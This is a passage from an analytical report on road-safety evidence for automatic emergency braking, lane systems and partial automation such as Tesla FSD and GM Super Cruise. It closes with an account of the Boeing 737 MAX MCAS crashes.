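If lane systems are on for only about half of driving, a 5.3% reduction across all driving would mean a reduction of about 10.6% when they are on. This assumes that, apart from the systems' effect, drivers are equally likely to run off the road whether the systems are on or off. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Drivers might switch the systems off on winding roads, where they are most at risk, or only confident drivers might switch them off, with or without good reason.

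A backup's benefit depends on how often it is on as well as how well it works when on. Suppose one version of lane-keeping assistance steers firmly and prevents 20% of road departures when on, but annoys drivers so much that they use it for only a fifth of their driving. It would prevent 4% of departures overall. A gentler version that prevents 8% and stays on all the time would prevent twice as many. Making the system impossible to switch off would solve the problem of low use only if false activations were rare enough to be safe. Even then, drivers could resist it through the steering wheel.

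Drivers' habits might also help explain why these systems reduce crashes less in fleet vehicles, such as company and rental cars. Aukema and colleagues found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 43% in vehicles first sold to fleets and by 50% in those sold to private buyers. But they knew only who first bought each vehicle, not who was driving or which systems were switched on. PARTS hopes to use data sent by the cars to find out whether each system was on before a crash.

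### The US standard and the proposed delay

NHTSA has proposed delaying the US AEB standard by two years, citing the trouble that 2025 models had at high speed and in low light. That proposal should be judged against this record. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. Carmakers also worry about false braking, although the standard includes tests for false activation.

The argument against waiting is that the standard would require better performance in some of the conditions where AEB most needs to improve. PARTS found that AEB prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, including fatal and serious ones, and that pedestrian AEB prevented fewer than one in ten of the relevant crashes. A car sold with a weak system in 2030 could still be on the road in the 2040s.

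Carmakers can reply that AEB's estimated reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% to 52% without any federal requirement. Those figures cover all rear-end crashes, most of which injure nobody. The newer systems also had higher estimates for pedestrian crashes and for fatal or serious rear-end crashes, but PARTS couldn't rule out chance, so voluntary progress is least certain for the most harmful crashes.

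The worry about false braking is also a stronger reason to delay some requirements than others. It applies most strongly at 62 mph, where the car has to start braking well over a second before impact. At 30 mph it can wait until about three-quarters of a second before impact, so the main difficulty at night is detecting the pedestrian at all. NHTSA could give carmakers more time for high-speed braking while keeping the 2029 deadline for detecting pedestrians in the dark at town speeds.

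## Insurance claims and the Nissan and BMW comparison

Many crashes are never reported to the police. A driver who bumps the car ahead in a queue may just exchange details and call her insurer. The IIHS says its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Like the researchers who use police records, HLDI compares cars with and without each system, and it has compared Nissans and BMWs this way to see whether partial automation prevents any crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) doesn't.

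### What claims data record

HLDI measures claim frequency, which is the number of claims per insured vehicle year. One car insured for a year counts as one vehicle year, and so do two cars insured for six months each. HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) explains the five types of coverage, each of which pays for something different:

| Coverage | What it pays for |
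| --- | --- |
| Property damage liability | Damage that an at-fault driver does to other people's vehicles and property |
| Collision | Damage to the insured driver's own vehicle |
| Bodily injury liability | Injuries that an at-fault driver causes to people outside her vehicle |
| Medical payments | Injuries to the insured driver and her passengers, in states where the at-fault driver pays first |
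| Personal injury protection | Injuries to people in the insured vehicle, whoever was at fault, in "no-fault" states |

Property damage liability claims are the most useful type for studying AEB. A driver who hits the vehicle ahead is usually at fault, so the driver's insurer pays for the damage to that vehicle. A car that runs into a ditch may damage only itself, and that claim falls under collision coverage.

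HLDI's data don't show what kind of crash led to a claim, what kind of road it happened on, or whether a system was on at the time. A motorway pile-up and a scrape in a car park can each count as one property-damage claim.

This dilutes the effect of any system that prevents only some kinds of crash. In police records, AEB roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead. If those crashes made up a fifth of property-damage claims, halving them would reduce total claims by only 10%, about the size of the reductions HLDI finds. The dilution is greater for partial automation, because people use it mainly on motorways and most claims come from elsewhere.

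HLDI adjusts for factors including the driver's age, sex and marital status, the state, and the number of vehicles per square mile. But it counts exposure in years rather than miles, and it can't adjust for how carefully someone drives.

### Crash-avoidance features and the Mazda study

HLDI's results for crash-avoidance features generally agree with the police records. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years and compares six bundles of features. The most basic bundle has only AEB and a collision warning. Successive bundles add:

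- adaptive cruise control (ACC), lane-departure warning and automatic high beams
- lane-keeping assistance
- pedestrian detection
- an alert for tired or distracted drivers
- automatic braking in reverse

IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 13% lower with the basic bundle and 39% lower with the fullest. Claims for injuries to people outside the car were 9% and 21% lower, respectively, although the 21% reduction was not statistically significant.

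The extra features can't account for all of the difference between 13% and 39%, because the larger bundles came on newer cars and Mazda had improved its AEB by then. The biggest additional reductions came with pedestrian detection, which arrived as part of the newer AEB, and with automatic braking in reverse. Reversing is a small part of driving, but low-speed incidents in car parks make up most insurance claims. The alert for tired drivers brought no measurable further reduction. It works only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so it may rarely have been active.

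Mazda (2026) welcomed the study as independent support for its approach and listed "driver monitoring technologies" among the features helping to reduce claims. HLDI's results support this for the braking systems but not for the driver alert.

Most of the bundles also had a higher average cost per claim. Sensors are expensive to replace, but the average can rise even if repairs cost the same as before. If a group of cars has eight claims of $1,000 and two of $12,000, the average is $3,200. If AEB prevents four of the small claims, the total falls from $32,000 to $28,000, but the average rises to about $4,700. Insurers therefore look at total losses, which for property damage were lower with every bundle.

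None of the Mazda bundles included lane centering, so the study can't show whether partial automation adds any benefit beyond AEB. The best evidence from insurance claims on that question still comes from older Nissans and BMWs.

### How HLDI changed its reading of ProPILOT Assist

An earlier HLDI study of Tesla's Model S had found 13% fewer collision claims after a software update introduced Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. But software updates had also added other features, so HLDI couldn't tell which feature was responsible.

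The Nissan Rogue offered a better test. Nissan had sold the car with AEB, then with ACC as well, and in 2018 it added its partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, as an option. HLDI's 2019 study compared cars with different combinations of these systems and estimated ProPILOT's effect over and above the others:

| Coverage | Change in claims with ProPILOT | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
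| Property damage liability | −12% | −23% to +1% |
| Collision | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Bodily injury liability | −43% | −70% to +10% |
| Medical payments | −30% | −58% to +16% |
| Personal injury protection | −28% | −47% to −2% |

HLDI concluded that early evidence indicated ProPILOT was preventing crashes, but warned that it might be premature to credit lane centering, since lane systems had not consistently reduced claims before. Another possible explanation was that lane centering made people use ACC more. In a trial of a Volvo with both options, drivers used partial automation three times as much as ACC alone.

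The evidence was weaker than the conclusion suggested. Only one of the five reductions was statistically significant. If ProPILOT had no effect and the five results were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would look significant. All five results were reductions, but they aren't independent evidence, because a single crash can produce claims under several coverages.

The study also had very little data on ProPILOT. Cars with the system accounted for 2% of the insured time, or roughly 9,000 vehicle years. HLDI measured the 12% reduction against Rogues with ACC, which had 4% more property-damage claims than otherwise similar Rogues without it. That increase was probably noise, but it made ProPILOT look more effective. Rogues with ProPILOT had only about 8% fewer claims than Rogues with neither system (1.04 × 0.88 = 0.92).

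HLDI repeated the analysis in 2021, adding model year 2019 cars. According to the IIHS, Rogues with AEB had 8% fewer property-damage claims than those without it, much as before, but neither ACC nor ProPILOT was associated with any further reduction. This is what we would expect if the earlier AEB estimate reflected a real effect and the earlier ProPILOT estimate was mostly chance.

### Why better braking confused the BMW results

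HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) drew on far more driving, about 8 million insured vehicle years including Minis. BMW sold its systems in four packages, and HLDI compared each of them with cars that had none:

| Package | Change in property-damage claims | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision and lane-departure warnings | +3% | −5% to +11% |
| Warnings and AEB | −13% | −16% to −10% |
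| Warnings, AEB and ACC | −25% | −35% to −13% |
| Driving Assistant Plus (all of these with lane centering and an alert for crossing traffic) | −25% | −29% to −21% |

The benefit in the fourth row, with partial automation, is double that of AEB in the second. The third row shows that this improvement came with the ACC package and that lane centering added almost nothing. When HLDI published an earlier version of the study, its senior vice president Matt Moore suggested that lane centering added so little because the system was intended only for freeways (Insurance-Canada.ca, 2020).

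The larger reduction could come from ACC, from better AEB, or from both. ACC keeps a longer following distance, which should make a car less likely to hit the vehicle ahead. But the BMWs with ACC also had better AEB. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS follow-up to HLDI's work, found that BMWs with ACC combined radar and a camera, and their AEB worked at all speeds. The AEB on BMWs without ACC relied on a single sensor and on some models worked only up to 35 mph.

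For the same reason, Cicchino did not compare rear-end crashes among the BMWs. If those with partial automation had hit fewer vehicles from behind, it would have been unclear whether the driver and software had supervised each other better or the AEB had worked at higher speeds. Comparing cars with partial automation to cars with only AEB is fair only if the AEB is the same.

Comparing Driving Assistant Plus with the ACC package would avoid this problem, since both came with the better AEB. But BMWs with ACC and no lane centering made up less than 1% of the insured time. If we treat the two estimates in the table as independent, their confidence intervals imply that adding lane centering could have changed property-damage claims by anything from about a 15% decrease to a 16% increase. The two estimates are both 25% partly by luck, so the match isn't strong evidence that lane centering had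 no effect.

### Cicchino's check on slow roads

Claims from car parks and city streets could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Cicchino looked for one in police crash records from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, using the same Nissan and BMW models. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. She estimated each group's mileage from odometer readings and calculated crashes per mile.

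On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT hit the vehicle ahead 26% less often than Rogues with AEB alone. They also drifted out of their lane 25% less often than Rogues with lane-keeping assistance alone. Both results were borderline statistically significant, and together they looked like the benefit that HLDI's data had been too crude to show.

But Cicchino also ran the same comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. ProPILOT's lane centering doesn't work below 37 mph unless the car is following another vehicle, and drivers use these systems far less on local roads. If ProPILOT was preventing the motorway crashes, the difference should have nearly disappeared on slow roads. It didn't (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

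| Fewer crashes with ProPILOT | Motorways | Roads of 35 mph or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, compared with AEB alone | 26% (0% to 45%) | 43% (20% to 59%) |
| Drifting out of the lane, compared with lane-keeping assistance alone | 25% (0% to 44%) | 31% (7% to 49%) |

Epidemiologists call this kind of test a negative control. They look for an effect where the treatment can't have caused one, and if they find it, they know the groups differ in some other way. A system that is mostly off can't prevent 43% of rear-end crashes, so something else about the Rogues with ProPILOT, or about their drivers, must account for most of that difference. The same factor could also affect their crash rates on motorways.

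One possible explanation is headlights. The IIHS rated the headlights on Rogues of that age poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and it says Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. The crash records fit this explanation. Before any adjustment, Rogues with ProPILOT drifted out of their lane on motorways 12% less often in daylight than those with lane-keeping assistance alone, and 41% less often in the dark.

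Headlights probably don't explain the whole difference, however. In other IIHS research, headlights with the better rating reduced single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, much less than 41%. The Rogues with ProPILOT had only 21 lane-departure crashes in the dark, so the true difference could be as small as 15%. But headlights should matter less for rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the tail lights ahead, and rear-end crashes showed the largest difference on slow roads.

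The drivers may have differed too. In its first year, ProPILOT was an option only on the most expensive Rogue. Cicchino adjusted for age and sex. Drivers under 25 hit the vehicle ahead on motorways about two and a half times as often as those aged 25 to 64, and men did so 40% more often than women. Since groups as broad as men and women differ by that much, a difference in caution between people who buy the top model and people who don't could easily produce a gap of 26%.

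Differences in where people drove could also have hidden a benefit. Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers with ProPILOT did 30% of their miles on motorways and the others did 26%. Correcting for this would change the 26% reduction on motorways to 36%, and the 43% reduction on slow roads to about 40%. The reduction on slow roads would still be puzzling, but the reduction on motorways, where people use ProPILOT most, would no longer look much smaller.

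So it would be wrong to subtract the slow-road result from the motorway result and conclude that ProPILOT causes crashes. The two estimates are also too imprecise to support that conclusion, because they rest on only 73 and 54 crashes by cars with ProPILOT. The check shows that the motorway result isn't good evidence for a benefit, but we can't use it to estimate the true effect.

The BMW data showed no clear benefit from partial automation. BMWs with it drifted out of their lane on motorways 11% less often than those with lane-departure systems alone, but the confidence interval ran from a 32% decrease to a 17% increase. UMTRI had earlier compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's partial automation, on the same kinds of road. According to Cicchino, UMTRI reported no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane-departure crashes.

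### How large an effect these studies could have found

A finding of no benefit is informative only if the study could have detected one. Cicchino cites an estimate that just 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. Even if partial automation prevented all of these crashes whenever it was on, drivers would have to use it all the time to prevent the full 6%.

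In a trial of Volvo's system, however, drivers used it for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. General Motors customers who used Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the motorway miles where it was available, but drivers never used it in 28% of the cars that had it.

If a system is on for a fifth of motorway driving and prevents half of the relevant crashes during that time, it prevents 0.6% of all crashes (6% × 0.2 × 0.5), assuming the relevant crashes are spread evenly over motorway driving. A system that doubled the relevant crashes while it was on would increase all crashes by only 1.2%. HLDI's BMW comparison had a margin of error of roughly 15% in either direction, so it couldn't have detected either effect. The share of claims that partial automation could affect is probably even smaller than 6%, because insurers also pay for scrapes in car parks.

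The same arithmetic casts doubt on the early favorable results for ProPILOT. HLDI first reported a 12% drop in property-damage claims, about twice what a perfect system would achieve if it were always on and affected only those interstate crashes. Cicchino's 26% reduction is also hard to credit to the system alone. If Nissan's customers used ProPILOT as little as the drivers in the Volvo trial used their system, it could have reduced relevant crashes by at most 20%, even if it prevented every one while it was on.

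Looking only at motorways makes an effect easier to detect, but not by enough. Under the same assumptions, the system that halves crashes while it is on would reduce the relevant motorway crashes by 10%, and Cicchino's interval for the BMWs is far too wide to rule out a reduction of that size.

IIHS president David Harkey summed up the research in stronger terms, calling partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is sound advice for someone deciding whether to pay extra for safety, because no study of these cars has shown that partial automation makes them safer than AEB and lane-keeping assistance already do. But the data don't establish that the technology is only a convenience. The comparison may also understate the risk, since partial automation can encourage drivers to look at their phones.

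Cicchino was more careful, writing that there was no convincing evidence of a benefit and that people should treat partial automation as a convenience until there is. The studies haven't shown that it is useless or harmful. They also covered early systems, on cars that were five to eleven years old when the IIHS announced her results, and neither Nissan nor BMW still sells those versions.

Unlike partial automation, AEB showed a benefit in both Nissan studies. In Cicchino's data, AEB alone was associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes by Rogues on motorways, close to the figure from police records for all roads. Part of the contrast with partial automation arises because AEB's effect is easier to detect. But a machine backup also has a practical advantage unrelated to attention, because it can help on every trip, including the many on which a driver would never think to switch on partial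 automation.

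## Driving records and crash reports with partial automation switched on

The police and insurance studies compared cars that had partial automation with cars that didn't, so the miles driven with it switched off obscured any effect it had. Some carmakers' cars record when the system is on and transmit the data, which lets researchers count events per mile of supervised driving. But drivers still choose when to switch the system on, and the carmaker usually controls the data.

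### Super Cruise and hard braking

General Motors shared driving records from Super Cruise, its hands-free system, with researchers at the University of Michigan. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, followed 2,642 Cadillacs with Super Cruise and 1,196 similar Cadillacs with adaptive cruise control but not Super Cruise over 14 months from February 2020. Two of the paper's authors worked for GM. Drivers covered 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on, about 18% of their motorway driving.

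Under matched driving conditions, hard braking was 1.7 times as likely in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone as with Super Cruise on. The team repeated the work on 5,829 newer cars in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, 2024), this time comparing trips by the same car over the same stretch of road at similar times. Hard braking was 37% less frequent with Super Cruise when traffic flowed freely for nearly the whole stretch, and 22% less frequent when it did so for half the stretch.

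The two results agree, but hard braking is a weak proxy for crashes. The researchers counted any braking above 2.6 m/s², less than a third of a car's maximum in an emergency, so many of these events were probably firm stops rather than near misses. Engineers also design ACC to brake smoothly, so it could reduce hard braking without being safer.

A more serious problem with counting hard braking is that the most dangerous error may involve no braking at all. The count would have missed any driver in Volvo's test-track experiment who hit the object without touching the brake pedal.

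Drivers also choose which situations to leave to the software. They used Super Cruise more in free-flowing traffic, outside cities and in dry weather. A driver who sees trouble ahead may take over before she needs to brake hard, and her braking may then count as manual driving. Matching trips by road and time of day can't correct for that.

Severe crashes would be better evidence, but there were too few. The cars send an automatic notification after a severe impact, and neither study recorded one in a combined 4.5 million miles with Super Cruise on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, reports about 0.21 airbag-level crashes per million highway miles for manually driven Teslas. At that rate, the chance of no such crash in 4.5 million miles would still be nearly 40%. In the first study, the Cadillacs without Super Cruise sent no such notifications on the same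 roads either.

Police reports gave little evidence about Super Cruise's effect on crashes. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), a study that GM paid for, found only eight relevant crashes where the system's status was known. It was on during or near one of them. That is less than its 18% share of the driving, but if the system had no effect, there would still be about a 20% chance of it being on in none of the eight. The researchers calculated that if Super Cruise prevented a fifth of relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers used it a fifth of the time, detecting the benefit would take roughly 5,000 to 14,500 crashes, depending on how many of the cars had the system.

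The records are more informative about how people supervise. In the first study, the median stretch with Super Cruise on lasted 2.6 minutes, far less than the half hour in Volvo's experiment. But the median gap before the driver switched it on again during the same trip was 49 seconds, so several short stretches could add up to a long period of supervision. In the second study, the car reminded the driver to pay attention in about half of all stretches, and 90% of the time the warnings went no further. In 19 cases the car told the driver to take over and eventually stopped in its lane, so Super Cruise also backs up a driver who doesn't respond.

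### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla has far more data. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also Level 2, but it works on city streets as well as highways, and it handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. Tesla publishes how far its cars travel per "major collision", meaning one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported these figures in February:

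| Driving | Miles per major collision |
| --- | --- |
| Tesla with FSD on | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with AEB and other active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Older Tesla driven manually, without those features | 860,000 |
| Average US driver | 660,000 |

The FSD figure is based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By mid-2026, Electrek was still reporting the same figures for FSD and the average driver.

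Most of the eightfold safety advantage Tesla reports for FSD over the average American driver has nothing to do with FSD. Cars on American roads average over 12 years old and often lack AEB. Teslas with active safety features go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average car when people drive them manually. Compared with those Teslas, cars using FSD go 2.4 times as far. Even this comparison may not fully remove the effect of vehicle age, because the FSD figures in Tesla's dashboard come only from cars with its newer computer hardware, while the manual group seems to include older cars.

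The headline also compares different kinds of crash. In a letter to NHTSA that drew on a Reuters investigation, two senators listed faults in Tesla's figures (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but its figure for the average driver included crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of them less severe. The senators noted that federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used. This mismatch inflates the factor of eight but not the factor of 2.4, because Tesla counts crashes the same way for both groups of its own cars.

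Some crashes are missing from Tesla's data because the company relies on its cars to transmit crash data, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Manually driven Teslas can lose data in the same way, so the missing data mainly distorts the comparison with other cars.

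### How road mix can create an apparent advantage

Drivers use FSD disproportionately on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Tesla's dashboard gives enough detail to work out how much this matters. The table uses North American data from January to October 2025:

| Type of road | Major collisions per million manual miles | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
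| Highway | 0.21 | 45.7% | 63.1% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.46 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 0.76 | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| Local access | 1.00 | 11.3% | 4.3% |

Suppose FSD were exactly as safe as a person driving a Tesla on every type of road. Weighting the collision rate on each road type by its share of manual miles gives 0.51 major collisions per million miles, while weighting by its share of FSD miles gives 0.39. FSD would appear to cut major collisions by 22%, but the difference would come entirely from the mix of roads.

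FSD's actual rate in that period was 0.20, which is 61% lower than 0.51 and 49% lower than 0.39. Road mix therefore exaggerates FSD's advantage but doesn't account for most of it.

The breakdown by road type is the best part of Tesla's case. On each type of road, Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with the Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW. The breakdown also addresses one of Koopman's objections, since the figures he criticised in November 2025 separated only highways from all other roads.

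FSD's early European results are better still. EVWire (2026) reports that FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles between April and late July, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million miles. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. zecar advises caution until a third party or European regulators can check the figures.

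But two miles on the same type of road can carry very different risks. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving is, and that it can't establish cause and effect. Koopman points to reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves some of the hardest miles to the driver. Selection can also make the software look worse. Super Cruise drivers, for instance, were more likely to use it at night.

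If selection alone explained the remaining 49% difference, manual miles would have to be about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. That may be plausible, because Cicchino found a 43% difference in rear-end crashes between two groups of Nissans on slow roads, where partial automation was mostly off.

### Crashes after the driver takes over

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD drives into a dangerous position and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

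The choice of window could matter because Tesla counted only 382 major collisions with FSD in the ten months. About 370 more would have raised FSD's collision rate to the manual rate for the same mix of roads. A longer window probably wouldn't add that many, since five seconds is enough to cover sudden failures like the one Volvo staged, where drivers had about three seconds. A thirty-second window would also include some crashes caused entirely by the driver. Tesla could resolve much of this dispute by publishing its results for both windows.

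Whichever window Tesla uses, its collision rate is an estimate of *e* × *m* in the crash formula and doesn't give either one separately. A low rate could mean that FSD rarely makes dangerous errors, or that the driver or AEB catches most of them.

The figures are a partial test of whether better software can lead to more crashes by making drivers less vigilant. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% on urban collectors, and Tesla says drivers took over less often. Any loss of vigilance on these city streets was therefore too small to cancel the improvement in the software, unless drivers had also started using FSD in easier conditions. On highways the rate rose by 17%, but there were so few crashes in 2024 that the true change could be anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise.

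Koopman concluded that the November figures showed nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might or might not find it more dangerous than manual driving. He is right about the headline figures, but the later breakdown supports a slightly stronger conclusion. For supervised FSD to be 50% more dangerous than driving a Tesla manually, the miles driven manually would have to be inherently about three times as dangerous as the FSD miles on the same type of road, which seems unlikely. FSD could still be modestly more dangerous than manual driving, or much safer.

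Tesla has claimed much more than its data support. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives. That figure was based on American data and on the assumption that Teslas running FSD replaced every vehicle.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, says the rule covers crashes that involve an injury, a death or a towed vehicle. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total.

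Tesla reported 236 crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla's record month* that four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. The totals cover both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system.

We can't tell from these counts whether Tesla's systems are more dangerous than other companies', or whether they are getting worse. Lambert accepts that Tesla probably has more miles of partial automation than any other carmaker. Electrek reported that the fleet's daily FSD mileage roughly doubled between January and late April, from 14 million to 29 million, so the number of crashes could rise even if the crash rate fell.

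As the senators note in their letter, NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so anyone outside Tesla needs another source of mileage to calculate a crash rate. At 29 million miles a day, the fleet would have covered about 900 million FSD miles in July, which works out to one reported crash every 3.8 million miles. The mileage comes from Tesla, so this estimate isn't independent. The mileage is also a poor match for the crash count, which includes Autopilot but covers only the United States.

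Fortune (2026) gives an outside estimate for a different service, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for the average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxi count may include lighter collisions, since Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h. The robotaxi rate is also weak evidence of how safe cars are when their owners supervise them.

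The reports could still help explain why individual crashes happened, but Tesla withholds most of the relevant information. Lambert found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to work. Tesla says this information is commercially confidential. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Without the redacted information, outsiders usually can't tell whether the software made an error, whether the driver tried to correct it, or whether another road user caused the crash.

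### A fatal left turn and the NHTSA investigation

Lambert has tried to fill these gaps by matching Tesla's reports to police and news accounts. Just before 1 a.m. on 12 July 2026, a Tesla Model 3 being used as a rideshare car turned left off Route 301 in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, across the path of a motorcycle. State police said the Tesla failed to yield. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died. The matching federal report gives the car's speed as 20 mph and lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged".

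If the system was still on during the turn, the software made a dangerous error and the driver didn't correct it. At 20 mph, a car crosses a 3.7-metre-wide lane in about 0.4 seconds, so a driver who waited to see whether the software would yield would have had almost no time to stop it. But these reports can count a system as "engaged" if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the public version doesn't show whether the driver had taken over.

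NHTSA can see what Tesla redacts, and it has been investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that after about a year and a half the agency upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, which covers nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles. According to Land Line's account of the agency's documents, FSD failed to detect poor visibility and didn't alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

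These crashes resemble the low-sun example because glare or fog that obscures the view of FSD's cameras also makes it harder for the driver to see what the software has missed. Tesla's AEB may depend on the same cameras.

Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. The agency replied that failures had occurred both before and after updates. NHTSA could close the case without finding a defect, or require a recall. Koopman noted in November 2025 that NHTSA was also investigating whether Tesla had under-reported severe crashes, an omission that would affect both the federal counts and Tesla's own collision rates.

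## Investigations of machines that overrode people wrongly

The Full Self-Driving crashes that NHTSA is examining involve software that failed to react to a danger. A machine backup can also make the opposite error and override a person when nothing is wrong. In the worst known cases, in 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands, and 346 people died.

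### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and at steep angles they produced lift that made the nose too easy to pull up. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. It worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The pilot was therefore the primary controller, and MCAS intervened near the limits of safe flight, much as Guardian is meant to do in a car.

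MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too large. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was also under high g-forces. When test flights showed that MCAS was needed at low speeds too, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS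 started again.

The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each MCAS activation, and nothing limited the total. On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled that for MCAS because MCAS was designed for situations in which the pilot was already pulling back.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about three seconds. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

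The first known failure did not end in a crash. In October 2018, engineers at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain flipped two switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit had helped the crew work out what to do. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the crew's defect entry after landing was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault.

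The same aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered MCAS with his trim switches more than twenty times, and each time it started again. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo what MCAS had done. The jet hit the sea thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Euronews (2019) reported that investigators concluded nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction. The investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019) describes Boeing in *Lion Air Flight 610* as the catalyst for the disaster, but says the other failures were also necessary.

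Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, then told airlines to use the two cut-off switches if the stabiliser kept pushing the nose down. On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew used the switches.

But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and at the aircraft's speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The pilots switched the power back on, apparently to use the electric trim. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

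Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to bad sensor data. France's accident investigators, BEA (2023), agreed about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, particularly between the sensor's failure and MCAS's first activation. The American board, NTSB (2023), also said the report paid too little attention to human performance, and it disputed several findings.

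Those criticisms do little to excuse the design, though they may be right, and slowing down would have made the hand wheel easier to turn. When an automated backup acts wrongly, the person has to back it up, and Boeing had counted on pilots to do this almost every time. MCAS is known to have misfired on three flights, and the crew recovered on only one of them, with a third pilot's help.

### What the redesign changed

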